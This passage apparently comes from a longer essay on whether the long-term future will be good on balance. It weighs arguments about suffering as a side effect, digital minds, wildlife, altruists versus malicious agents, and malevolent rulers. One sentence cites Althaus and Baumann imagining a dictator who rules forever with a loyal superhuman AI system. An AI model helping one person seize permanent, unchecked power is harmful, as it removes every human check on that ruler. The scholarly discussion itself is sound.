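Jacy Anthis says in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) that this history supports both sides. If the suffering of farmed animals is unintended, that is some evidence that people want good more than bad. But it is also evidence that intentions matter less than one might hope, and perhaps less than they used to, since factory farming is recent. Anthis finds the net effect unclear. He adds that one could even call the suffering intentional, because humanity can end it and chooses not to.

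### West's argument that suffering is inefficient

Ben West used to think that the future would probably be bad if humans survived, largely because the number of suffering farmed animals had grown so much faster than the number of people. An acquaintance changed his mind over lunch in 2014, and West published the acquaintance's argument in 2017. In outline:

1. People are generally lazy, not evil.
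2. Suffering will therefore persist only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient ways of doing things do not seem to involve suffering, so people will abandon the ways that do as technology improves.
4. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology keeps lowering the effort required.

Therefore, the future will contain less suffering, and it will be good.

West supports the claim about laziness with what people buy. Some people are vegan, many more pay extra for animal products they believe to be less cruel, and a few buy chocolate made without slave labour. No large group pays extra for more cruelty. This seems right, but the extra people are willing to pay may be small. Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted in 2018 that most people say they care about farm animals, while indirect questioning suggests they care much less than they say. Meat consumption per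 person had also been rising for more than fifty years by then.

Suffering could persist even where it saves no effort. Silk takes far more labour than most fibres, yet people kill billions of silkworms a year for it because they like silk. West himself imagines today's opponents of genetically modified food campaigning against cultured meat, which is grown from cells without raising an animal. Anthis lists activities in space that could involve great suffering and that better technology would not obviously make harmless, including safaris, war games, scientific experiments and religious practices.

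Some suffering also continues unless somebody makes an effort to stop it. Anthony DiGiovanni raises this point about wild animals in a detailed 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He finds it plausible that giving up meat will become the lazy option. But the lazy option for wild animals is to leave them as they are, because reducing their suffering would take a large coordinated project. Many people also oppose interfering with nature, including many who are vegan for ethical reasons.

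### Whether suffering could be useful

West is optimistic mostly because of the claim that efficient methods do not need suffering. Trucks replaced horses and mules, and West suggests that industrialisation helped end slavery in the United States because much of the country no longer needed it to create wealth. Cultured meat may likewise help end factory farming, since growing a whole animal to eat part of it wastes a lot of feed.

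But these examples do not show that suffering was what made the old methods inefficient. Trucks replaced horses because horses are slow, tire easily and need feeding even when idle. Trucks would have replaced them just as quickly if horses felt nothing. The link between suffering and inefficiency may therefore be an accident of biology and need not hold for digital minds, which have none of these physical limitations.

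West has defended a more modest version with an example from computing. Quicksort is a very efficient procedure for putting a list in order, and presumably nothing suffers when a computer runs it. West would expect an alternative that suffered while it sorted to be slower, because the suffering would take up computation that does no sorting. He does not know whether this holds for more complex programs. Sorting a list requires no motivation, but an agent that has to learn from its mistakes in an unfamiliar environment may need something to make it avoid them, as pain does in animals. Before giving the sorting example, West had written that he was more worried than in 2017 that suffering might be useful. He suggested that the most efficient paperclip maximiser might be one that is very sad about the lack of paperclips.

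A different problem arises when people want a mind to be conscious. Someone who wants to live in a realistic historical or fantasy world may want its other inhabitants to have real feelings, and simulating conscious people might be the easiest way to achieve this. An experimenter studying how minds respond to distress cannot use machines that feel nothing. West accepts that his claim becomes less reasonable the more uses there are for consciousness, and for suffering in particular. But he replies that a few examples would not make the whole future bad, since most computing might still involve no suffering.

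Technology also improves the cruel methods. Sensors and machine learning can detect illness in a crowded shed, which lets farmers keep more animals with fewer losses. And if farmers look for the animal that turns feed into protein most cheaply, they may well choose insects, and it takes an enormous number of insects to produce a tonne of food. So even if cultured meat eventually replaces farmed meat, the number of farmed animals could grow a great deal first.

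Even if all four premises are true, West's conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Replacing a suffering worker with an unconscious machine removes the worker's happiness as well as the suffering. A civilisation that always chose the lazy option might contain very little feeling of any kind, so its value would be close to zero. West answers that the future could either become so alien that its inhabitants have neither good nor bad experiences, or keep enough human values that they have good lives. If the first possibility has no value and the second has positive value, the expected value is positive. This answer leaves out alien futures in which minds suffer, which the efficiency argument was supposed to rule out.

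### Where vast side effects could come from

Factory farms would be only a small part of a future in which settlers can use the energy of whole stars. Sentient tools, or minds made for work, could be much more numerous. Nobody knows how such minds would feel by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but designers of digital minds would not have to do the same. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that designers who cared at all about their tools would probably give them lives that are good on balance. They also think that even a little concern could prevent most of the suffering, because designers could avoid it while keeping most of the productivity.

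This depends on whether the powerful care about minds very unlike their own. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand. Digital minds are even less like us than chickens are, and DiGiovanni thinks people may repeat the mistake, though he acknowledges that it may be too early to extrapolate from today's attitudes.

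Anthis asks whether the beings that can suffer will also have the power to protect themselves. Suffering should be rarer if minds can leave bad situations or bargain for better ones. Builders might also leave the capacity to suffer out of any mind that does unpleasant work. But he thinks that "small, weird minds" with no political power could be very numerous, and that their makers may control them from the start. Such minds would have nothing to trade, so they might benefit no more than pigs have from the cooperation that has made life better for most humans.

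Simulations could add many more minds. A future company could run thousands of copies of a popular game, each with its own conscious characters, and a research institute could simulate a whole history many times with slightly different starting conditions. Computing power would be so plentiful that even if only a tiny share of people wanted such simulations, the number of minds could be astronomical.

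Settlers might also take animals with them. When the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed space colonies in 1974, he expected much of their protein to come from poultry and pork. Browning and Veit think settlers might farm animals as an easy source of protein, and might terraform planets, making them habitable by creating ecosystems on them. Even a few founding animals would multiply quickly in a flourishing ecosystem. But a civilisation of digital people would have little reason to raise animals.

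DiGiovanni calculates that even with a one-in-a-million chance that humans would spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, the expected amount of new wildlife would equal all the wildlife on Earth today. For someone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer and gives suffering special weight, the expected harm could outweigh any good humans might do for wild animals on Earth.

However, a million living planets would need little of the energy available to a civilisation that uses whole stars. Newberry estimates that the Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so a million such planets would need only about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output. Biological wildlife could therefore determine whether a modest settlement of space is good or bad, but it could hardly matter as much as hedonium or dolorium made on the scale that Shulman imagined. Simulated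 wildlife could matter that much, because a civilisation might devote entire stars to simulating it.

### Extrapolating from today's animals

Insects and spiders far outnumber farmed animals even now. According to figures cited by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, at any time there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Whether expansion by a civilisation like ours would be good therefore depends heavily on how much an insect counts morally.

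The two authors use the number of neurons as a rough guide to how conscious an animal is likely to be. When they weight animals by neuron count, happy humans get most of the weight and the total is positive. The total becomes negative when they use the square root of the count, because most of the weight then goes to suffering wild animals.

To see the reversal in a simplified case, suppose there are 100,000 insects for every human, each with a millionth as many neurons. If we weight lives by neuron count, the insects together count for a tenth of a human. If we weight by the square root of neuron count, each insect counts for a thousandth of a human, and together they count for 100 humans. If human lives are as good per unit of weight as insect lives are bad, switching to the square root changes the total from clearly positive to strongly negative.

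With today's 100 million or more insects and spiders per human, they would outweigh the human by at least a hundred to one even if we counted by neurons. To get a positive total, we have to expect far fewer insects per human in future, assume that insect lives are close to neutral, or give insects even less weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to humans to fall considerably. Browning and Veit are less sure that wild animal numbers will fall, since a mass extinction reduces the number of species but not necessarily the number of animals, and a warmer climate could allow insects to spread further north and south.

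Neuron counts may be a poor guide to welfare. Browning and Veit find attempts to weight welfare by neuron count unconvincing, and cite a report by Adam Shriver for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Shriver found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. An Effective Altruism Forum comment on *Longtermism and Animals* replies that neuron counts explain later estimates from the same project, in a book by Bob Fischer, fairly well. Someone might therefore use neuron counts as a rough summary of those estimates without believing that neurons are what matters.

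The choice of weights matters less when we compare wild invertebrates with farmed ones. A commenter on the farmed-animal forecast estimates that ants, termites, mites and other small soil animals together have about 413 million times as many neurons as all farmed fly larvae and mealworms. With square-root weights, the soil animals' total welfare, which the commenter takes to be negative, is about two billion times as large as that of the farmed insects.

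We also don't know whether wild lives are bad on balance. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, and several writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. Browning and Veit doubt this, although they agree that suffering in the wild is widespread. If they are right, spreading wildlife through space might be a good side effect.

### Whether optimisation would still outweigh side effects

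Brauner and Grosse-Holz trust their argument about what future agents will want more than this extrapolation. They reason that an indifferent agent affects powerless beings only through side effects, which are random in expectation. These should partly cancel, since some make minds better off and others worse off. Deliberate efforts to create value do not cancel, and they produce much more value per unit of resources.

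The weak point is the assumption of randomness. On a farm, space, time outdoors and slow growth all cost money, so cutting costs tends to make animals worse off. DiGiovanni takes factory farming and the oppression of humans as evidence that the powerful will mistreat the powerless for even a mild convenience. Whether digital minds would face the same pressure depends on whether their comfort would cost their owners money. A digital worker needs no extra space to feel well, so making it comfortable might cost nothing. But if distress makes it work harder, competition between owners could push nearly all such workers toward distress.

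In the worked example, the total would fall to zero if the 97.9% of resources that nobody optimises averaged about −19 per unit instead of −1. That is roughly a fiftieth as bad as dolorium. Farms and ecosystems seem unlikely to average anything close to that, since most of their energy goes into growing and moving bodies. Digital workers have no bodies to maintain, so a large population of them in constant distress might reach it without anyone being cruel.

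DiGiovanni also doubts that good intentions would protect the future as much as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect. The values that spread furthest may be those that favour more life for its own sake, and agents who hold them could increase suffering along with the population while believing they were doing good. On a strongly suffering-focused view, no amount of hedonium elsewhere would make up for that suffering.

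For those who do weigh happiness against suffering, it matters whether terrible side effects and deliberate value would occur in the same futures. Agents who care enough to make hedonium would probably also give up some resources to make working minds more comfortable, especially if the minds' owners would lose little by it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect altruistic and indifferent agents to find such trades. Side effects as bad as −19 per unit are therefore most likely in futures where altruists are few or cannot bargain. Where altruists are few, there would also be little hedonium to offset the side effects.

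## Why more agents may aim at good outcomes than at bad ones

Premise 3 of the optimistic argument is that agents will devote more resources to creating value than to creating disvalue. MacAskill defends this premise in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* and summarised his reasoning in the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that some agents systematically pursue good things because they are good, but very few are "effective anti-altruists" who systematically pursue bad things because they are bad. People do a lot of harm out of self-interest, and some out of confusion about what is good, but neither group wants the harm itself.

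MacAskill called this argument "very powerful", but he had also warned that all the arguments about whether the future will be good, both historical and theoretical, are fairly weak evidence.

The intention asymmetry can rest on what people want now, on how few possible goals are the exact opposite of ours, or on what better-informed agents would come to want. These grounds support different conclusions, though authors often conflate them.

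### What people want now

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people, past and present, have intended to be loving, friendly or altruistic more than sadistic, hateful or vengeful. Kind preferences also seem to be more general. Most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, while few people want suffering in general. This matters a great deal for space settlement, because someone who wants everyone to be happy might well want to fill a galaxy with happy people, whereas hatred usually has a particular target, such as a neighbouring nation, and gives no reason to fill a galaxy with suffering strangers.

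Laws can widen the gap between how many people pursue good outcomes and how many pursue bad ones, because societies forbid many ways of hurting people and hardly ever forbid helping them. Suppose 5% of a population want a group of powerless beings to suffer and 95% want them not to. In many societies, fewer than 5% would act on the cruel wish, because the majority would outlaw doing so. But if most people are indifferent to the group, as many are to farmed animals, a cruel minority faces fewer obstacles.

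The claim about motives concerns only what people want for its own sake. In a war, soldiers may want the enemy dead so that they can take the enemy's land. They may also hate the enemy so much that they want the enemy to suffer even if they gain nothing by it. Only the second wish is anti-parallel. If most of history's cruelty was a means to land, labour or safety, then most of it does not count against the intention asymmetry.

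Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance of motives is hard to quantify. They suggest comparing how much money people spend on kind and on cruel preferences, but don't give totals. Some state budgets clearly serve kind preferences. Budgets that clearly serve cruel ones are harder to find, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think at least part of military spending does.

Self-interest gives the optimist only limited support. MacAskill thinks most future beings will be able to control their circumstances and will tend to have good lives because they want to. But in *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano points out that self-interest is unlikely to lead anyone to create as many new people as they could, or to give each new generation the traits that would make it happy. Premise 3 concerns resources that agents deliberately use to create value, so it depends mostly on altruists.

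The amount of altruism also varies with history. MacAskill asks us to imagine the Romans developing an extremely powerful technology. About a tenth of the population owned slaves, the elite loved watching people kill each other in the Colosseum, and nobody held moral impartiality as an ideal. He also thinks slavery could easily never have been abolished. The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, yet Dutch petitions against slavery got almost no signatures.

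These examples weaken any forecast that altruists will control a large share of resources, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that altruists will outnumber malicious agents. Slave owners mostly wanted labour, and the Dutch who did not sign were presumably indifferent. When altruism fails to develop, the usual result seems to be that more people have orthogonal preferences, which reduces the resources devoted to good without increasing the resources devoted to bad. The Colosseum is a more worrying precedent, because the spectators enjoyed the violence itself.

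### Experiments on giving

Economists study altruism with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, some money, and the dictator decides how much to pass on to another participant, who cannot refuse or retaliate. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but many people give something.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), a paper about why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, collects research on how generosity, honesty and cooperation change with wealth and incentives. In several of the dictator-game studies it cites, people gave away a smaller share when the sum was larger. In some other experiments, people became less reluctant to lie as the reward for lying grew. But the paper also cites findings that young American adults became more cooperative over a period of 61 years,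 and that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did.

Suppose someone gives away $3 when they have $10 and $100 when they have $1,000. The gift is larger, but the share has fallen from 30% to 10%. If the share kept falling as wealth grew, the owner of a galaxy might devote only a tiny part of it to others. Optimised resources would then need a much higher yield to dominate the total, which is a problem for premise 2. Premise 3 would still hold if people also spent a smaller share of their wealth on cruelty as they grew richer. The standard dictator game doesn't test this, because the dictator can't pay to make the other participant worse off.

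The experiments are also very different from decisions about the long-run future. Dictators divide small sums while an experimenter watches, and some may give to look generous. The agents who shape the long-run future might be organisations, AI systems or people whose minds differ greatly from ours. At most, the experiments are evidence that many people alive today will give something to others without getting anything back.

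### How few goals are the opposite of ours

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an argument that does not assume future agents will resemble us. They reason that an agent could want vastly many things, so preferences that develop independently of ours are much more likely to be completely different from ours than exactly opposite. We should therefore expect alien goals to be orthogonal to ours, like those of the paperclip maximiser.

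We can model each goal as a direction in a space with *n* dimensions, where each dimension stands for something an agent could want more or less of. The cosine of the angle between two goals measures how much they agree. It is 1 for goals that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal goals and −1 for opposite ones. If we pick a direction at random, the cosine of its angle with our own goal is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1, so nearly every random goal is almost orthogonal to ours.

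This supports the claim that an alien agent would probably not be malicious, but it also implies that the agent would probably not be benevolent. Every goal whose cosine with ours is 0.9 has an opposite whose cosine is −0.9, and a random choice is equally likely to land on either. The size of the space therefore gives us no reason to expect more agents to optimise for good outcomes than for bad ones. That expectation would require something that makes agents' goals more likely to be close to ours than opposed to them. Descent from humans or deliberate attempts to give AI systems human values might do this, but hatred, revenge and threats would have the opposite effect.

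The model also fits human-like minds badly because their goals are not random. A mind that can recognise pain in others already has the concept it needs to want more pain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences clearly exist today. When they ask how far human values would be opposed to altruism about welfare, they rely on evidence about motives, not on the size of the space of goals.

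### What better-informed agents would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that future agents will be better able than we are to reflect on their values. These agents will probably be more intelligent and more rational, and they will have more time, more resources and a more advanced philosophy. They will also know more facts, and an experience machine, for example, might let them find out what it is like to be another creature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if future agents care about moral reflection, it will bring their preferences closer to those we would have after reflecting ourselves.

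Many agents may not care about reflecting on their values. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to question its interest in paperclips. Powerful humans have not been very keen on reflection either. MacAskill said he knew of nobody who had gained power and then hired moral philosophers and other advisers to help change their ideology, but knew of many who had immediately tried to make their ideology permanent.

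Even when agents do learn more, they may only get better at pursuing the ends they already have. Knowing more psychology, for example, could make a sadist more effective. The argument therefore works only if learning also changes what people want, which it probably does sometimes. Some people mistreat others because they believe them to be intellectually inferior, and MacAskill thinks fully informed agents could keep discriminating in this way only if they deceived themselves. But he rejects the view that most moral disagreement stems from false factual beliefs. He thinks people tend to look for facts that justify the values they already hold.

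Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a related argument for optimism. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about its consequences. Forethought is unconvinced that this is a good reason to expect values to converge.

The intention asymmetry holds even without convergence, as long as reflection turns more people from cruelty to kindness than the reverse. That seems likely for humans and for minds descended from them, because hatred often depends on false beliefs about its victims, and kindness seems to depend on false beliefs less often. It is much harder to say whether kind agents would also work out what is most valuable.

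DiGiovanni argues that if future people are better informed about ethics, we can expect them to do better than we would with the same technology, but what they do may still not be good on balance. Cultures that discourage reproduction tend to die out, so he expects a bias towards spreading life to persist even among people who reflect carefully.

### Whether altruists would keep their resources

Even if altruists start with more resources than malicious agents, they could lose those resources to rivals who care only about expanding. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain why evolution might favour those rivals. Early humans lived in small groups of close relatives, where helping others often helped to spread one's own genes. Nobody could calculate when it would, so people who simply enjoyed helping did better. Agents who plan far ahead can work out how much cooperation serves their own interests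 and provide no more. In the long run, selection might leave only preferences for one's own power and that of one's descendants.

Christiano thinks this view is mistaken. Whatever people want from the distant future, they have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the altruist started by making people happy, its rival could take over everything else. The altruist would do better to expand just as fast, or ally with others to stop the rival, and spend its resources on happiness later. Since both agents would do much the same things during the competition, selection could not favour one over the other.

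Christiano gives two reasons why the past has not looked like this. First, animals, including humans, rarely reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them expand only through immediate drives such as hunger and lust. Second, humans cannot reliably pass on their values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose views gradually move its values back towards those of the general population. Machine intelligence could remove both limits if its designers could choose their successors' values directly.

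Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own more. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. And those who care what government will look like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape it instead of to win today. So over time, Christiano argues, preferences about society in the very long run will gain influence relative to preferences about what happens to oneself. He believes that people's long-term preferences today are reasonably close to his own altruistic ones, though he bases this mainly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

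A commenter replied that this assumes that humans will build such far-sighted systems before much more evolution has taken place, that they will succeed in giving them altruistic values, and that the systems will be able to compete with less far-sighted rivals. Christiano conceded that he had not dealt with how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people will handle this well between 50% and 90%. He was more confident about competition, since an agent that cannot reason about the future seems likely to lose in the long run unless it first does something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The commenter still thought that systems with stable values might be too inefficient to survive.

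Neil Crawford examines the argument with a mathematical model in *Should we expect the future to be good*. He divides people into those who care about the long-term future and share Christiano's values, whom he calls aligned longtermists, and those who do not care about it, whom he calls shorttermists. The model uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population rises when the group grows faster than average. With two groups, it becomes

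d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*)

where *x* is the aligned longtermists' share, *a* is the rate at which they spread, and *b* is the rate at which shorttermists spread. If *a* always exceeds *b* by some fixed amount, *x* approaches 1. For example, if aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 while shorttermists spread at a rate of 1, they make up about 10% after five steps and about 60% after ten. A step could be a year, a decade or longer.

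Crawford then adds fanatics, people who care strongly about the future but have very different values, such as Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists. If fanatics start at only 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8, the aligned longtermists' share now peaks at about 20% after eight or nine steps, when fanatics already make up half of the population. The aligned longtermists' share then declines towards zero.

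No group is likely to keep a constant lead, so Crawford also considers ten fanatical groups that take turns spreading fastest. Each spreads at a rate of 2 for one step in ten and at 0.8 the rest of the time, an average of 0.92. Aligned longtermists who spread steadily at 1.5 can eventually outnumber them all, even if they start at 5% of the total and each fanatical group starts at 9.5%. Which group ends up largest depends on average rates over very long periods, and Crawford thinks we have no principled way of estimating these.

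Crawford lists considerations on both sides. Fanatical movements recruit well in times of fear, when people want a simple message and a strong group identity, and their leaders are more willing to seize power ruthlessly. Altruists tend to have more accurate beliefs and cooperate better. But they are also more cautious, and may hesitate to do anything irreversible because they know they could be wrong about the consequences of their actions and about their own values. People who don't care about the distant future may have fewer scruples about actions that happen to shape it. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

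However, most of Crawford's fanatics are not disvaluable optimisers, because they fight for something they believe to be good, as crusaders and Maoists did. If such people gained control, altruists would have fewer resources and the side effects could be horrific, but the resources devoted to suffering for its own sake might not rise much. The exception is an ideology that includes hatred of some group as an end in itself, as Nazism did.

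DiGiovanni objects more directly that patience serves any long-term goal. A paperclip maximiser would be perfectly patient, and so might a superintelligent sadist. He grants that the people who care about the distant future today tend to be altruists, partly because egoists do not expect to live to see it. But a dictator who could extend his life or upload his mind to a computer would have selfish reasons to plan for the next million years.

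In the replicator equation, two equally patient groups grow at the same rate, so if there are 100 patient altruists for every patient sadist today, selection for patience alone will preserve that ratio. Christiano's argument therefore gives some reason to expect an existing asymmetry to last, but selection for patience cannot create one. It also gives altruists no advantage over patient agents with orthogonal goals, who may far outnumber them.

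A commenter on Shulman's post about hedonium feared that civilisations that made pleasure would lose ground to those that only reproduced. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Shulman himself thinks that agents who want to create value would be only very slightly disadvantaged in a race to settle space. As in Christiano's argument, they could settle galaxies as fast as their rivals and make hedonium later. On a total view, a civilisation that won only half of the reachable galaxies would still create half of the value it could have created with all of them. But this argument requires the race to end at some point. If rivals could always seize territory from anyone who diverted resources from defence, altruists could never spare the resources to make hedonium.

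Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts the logic of Christiano's argument but gives it less weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that he doubts altruists who plan for the very long term would outcompete corporations and governments that plan for the medium term. He argues that humane values have only mild control over the present world, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. This is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it bears more on how many resources altruists will have than on whether they will have more than malicious agents, who also seem to have limited control over the present world.

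Competition might also end. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if evolution threatened to destroy what people value, future generations would quite likely coordinate to stop it, for instance by forming what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single authority at the highest level of decision-making. A singleton could protect other values indefinitely just as well as altruistic ones. As DiGiovanni notes, we would then have to ask whether singletons are likely to be benevolent, and arguments about selection would not help us answer that.

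### If minds can be redesigned

An agnostic objection to the intention asymmetry is that all the evidence about motives comes from one kind of mind, and our descendants may have other kinds. People already use drugs to change their moods and concentration, and later technology might let them choose how anxious, obedient or empathetic to be. Each change would influence the next. For example, parents might make their children less anxious, and this might also make the children more impulsive. When those children choose their own changes, they may worry less about the consequences and go further than their parents would have. Or a government might make its citizens more conformist, which might lead them to distrust outsiders. The agnostic concludes that nobody can say what people will want after thousands of such changes.

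Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept part of this, noting that some features of human culture are universal because all human brains are built in much the same way. Digital minds would not have this constraint, so their goals could drift far and fast. A worldwide ban on modifying minds might prevent that, but it would have to last as long as the technology did. Only a very powerful authority could enforce such a ban, and the outcome would then depend on that authority's values.

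The best reply is that good and bad goals can still differ in importance to the calculation even if we don't know what future agents will want. If redesigned minds could want almost anything, we should spread our belief over a vast number of goals, nearly all of them unrelated to ours. Agents would then deliberately create little value or disvalue in futures where their goals no longer derive from present motives. They would create much more of both where their goals still do, and the evidence about motives still applies to those futures.

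Some invented numbers can test this reply. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the link survives. If it does, agents devote 2% of resources to creating value and 0.05% to creating disvalue, a ratio of 40 to 1. If it breaks, random drift leads agents to devote equal shares to each. The overall ratio then depends on how large those equal shares are:

| Share devoted to each extreme if the link breaks | Expected share devoted to value | Expected share devoted to disvalue | Ratio |
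|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.201% | 0.006% | 34 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.209% | 0.014% | 15 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.290% | 0.095% | 3 to 1 |

If random goals almost never aim at the best or worst outcomes, even a 10% chance that the link survives preserves most of the asymmetry. If they do so more often, the ratio of good to bad is much lower, though it stays above 1 as long as drift favours neither side. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the combined expected value of the two extremes is negative if the worst outcomes are more than three times as bad as the best outcomes are good.

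Drift might also make good outcomes more likely than bad ones, or the reverse. People who choose traits for their children will mostly choose traits they approve of, so the first rounds of modification may well make people kinder. But if severe suffering is simple to produce and great value requires many things to go right together, more possible goals may lead to terrible outcomes than to wonderful ones.

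An agnostic can reject the whole calculation, because its result depends on how we divide up the possible goals. If we sort goals into good, bad and neutral and treat each class as equally likely, a goal has a one-in-three chance of being bad. If we instead list billions of specific goals and treat each as equally likely, the chance is tiny. The reply uses the second method, which seems more sensible because "neutral" covers so many different goals, but that is a judgment about the range of possible goals, and it doesn't follow from ignorance alone. Someone who thinks, as Crawford does, that we have no principled way to assign such probabilities will not accept any particular ratio.

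### Forty to one, or ten to one

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will, in expectation, devote 40 times as many resources to preferences that match those we would hold after reflection as to preferences that oppose them. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. Nobody has measured either figure, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs to their estimate "wild guesses".

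They use the ratio to ask whether a person who cares only about reducing disvalue should want humanity to settle space. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about on reflection, and that if it does, altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing the disvalue they found. Of the resources that agents devote to good or bad ends, about 2.5% would then go to creating disvalue and about 5% (20% × 25% × 97.5%) to relieving it. Settlement would therefore relieve about twice as much disvalue as agents deliberately created. They call this an upper bound because altruists might run out of disvalue to relieve.

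With a ratio of 10 to 1, the same method gives 10% for creating disvalue and 4.5% for relieving it, so settlement would create more than twice as much disvalue as it relieved. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1. The two guesses therefore lead someone with this moral view to opposite conclusions about settlement.

The guesses may also be about different things. DiGiovanni finds 40 to 1 too optimistic unless "altruistic" efforts include attempts to help that increase extreme suffering. But the harm done by agents who spread life with good intentions belongs with side effects and moral mistakes, because these agents are not disvaluable optimisers. Someone who agrees with DiGiovanni about these agents could still accept a ratio of 40 to 1 for the intention asymmetry, but would have to count the harm they do separately.

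The ratio also doesn't show what share of resources agents use to create either value or disvalue. Forty to one could mean that 4% of resources go to creating value and 0.1% to creating disvalue, or it could mean 0.004% and 0.0001%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explicitly allow that most resources may serve orthogonal preferences. Premise 2 requires a higher yield ratio if the shares are smaller.

Even a good survey of present motives would not settle the ratio of altruists' expected resources to those of malicious agents, because unlikely futures can have a large effect on it. Suppose altruists control 2% of resources in every possible future except those in which a malicious power takes everything, and malicious agents control nothing in the other futures. The ratio is then about 40 to 1 if the probability of such a takeover is 0.05%, and about 10 to 1 if it is 0.2%.

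## How deliberate production of bad outcomes could come about

The malicious takeover in that last example requires someone who wants suffering and can produce it on a huge scale. A sadistic ruler is the obvious candidate. But agents might also create extreme suffering because they think the victims deserve it, or because they threatened to do so to get something else. Designers could even mistakenly build a machine that creates it. The intention asymmetry doesn't rule out threats or mistakes, since neither requires anyone to want suffering for its own sake.

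### Malevolent rulers

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need constant admiration. Psychopaths are callous and bold, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy hurting people. Someone who scores high on one trait tends to score high on the others, and the traits are fairly stable over a lifetime.

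All four traits lie on a continuum, so how common malevolent people are depends on where we draw the line. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent suffer a minor mishap, but only a few would enjoy watching torture. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who clearly have at least some of the traits to a very high degree. According to *What is malevolence?*, people with dark traits can still have moral convictions.

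To fill a galaxy with suffering, a malevolent person would have to gain power, keep it until the technology existed, and then want to use it that way. The evidence is strongest for the first step. Hitler had the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people might be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, because narcissists and Machiavellians crave power and their traits may help them get it. Where politics is violent, anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage.

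The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and power may make ordinary people crueller. Extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than any leader's personality. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that personality matters too.

Dictators have so far been unable to keep power long enough because they die. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with a loyal superhuman AI system and a copy of his mind running on a computer. Such a dictator could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him.

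The last step is the most doubtful. Of the four traits, only sadism makes other people's suffering an end in itself. A narcissist who owned a galaxy might fill it with monuments to himself, which would waste it but not cause suffering. Even a sadist's pleasure seems to depend on victims he can watch or at least think about, so he might be satisfied with a number that was horrifying by historical standards but negligible next to Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds. A disvaluable optimiser in the full sense would want as much suffering as possible, including suffering that nobody would ever witness. Hitler, Stalin and Mao mostly directed their cruelty at real or imagined enemies, so it is poor evidence that any of them wanted to maximise suffering.

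Democracy and the separation of powers exist partly to stop malevolent people from gaining power, though revolutions and political instability weaken them. Althaus and Baumann would like to add tests that candidates for high office can't cheat, perhaps by measuring how their brains respond to other people's pain. Current tests are mainly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can answer dishonestly. The most dangerous people are probably callous but good at controlling their impulses, so they rarely end up in the prisons and clinics where psychologists could study them. Experienced politicians have also misjudged such people. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin.

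### Paying to make a stranger worse off

Unlike the dictator game, the joy-of-destruction game can be used to measure how many ordinary people would harm a stranger for its own sake. The economists Abbink and Sadrieh introduced it in *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009). Two anonymous players each receive some money, then decide how much of the other's money to destroy. Neither gains any money by destroying the other's.

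In the open version of the experiment, players always found out if their partner had destroyed their money. In the hidden version, a random draw could also destroy it, so players couldn't be sure their partner was to blame. The destruction rate was 8.5% in the open version and nearly 40% in the hidden one. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this experiment and those that followed.

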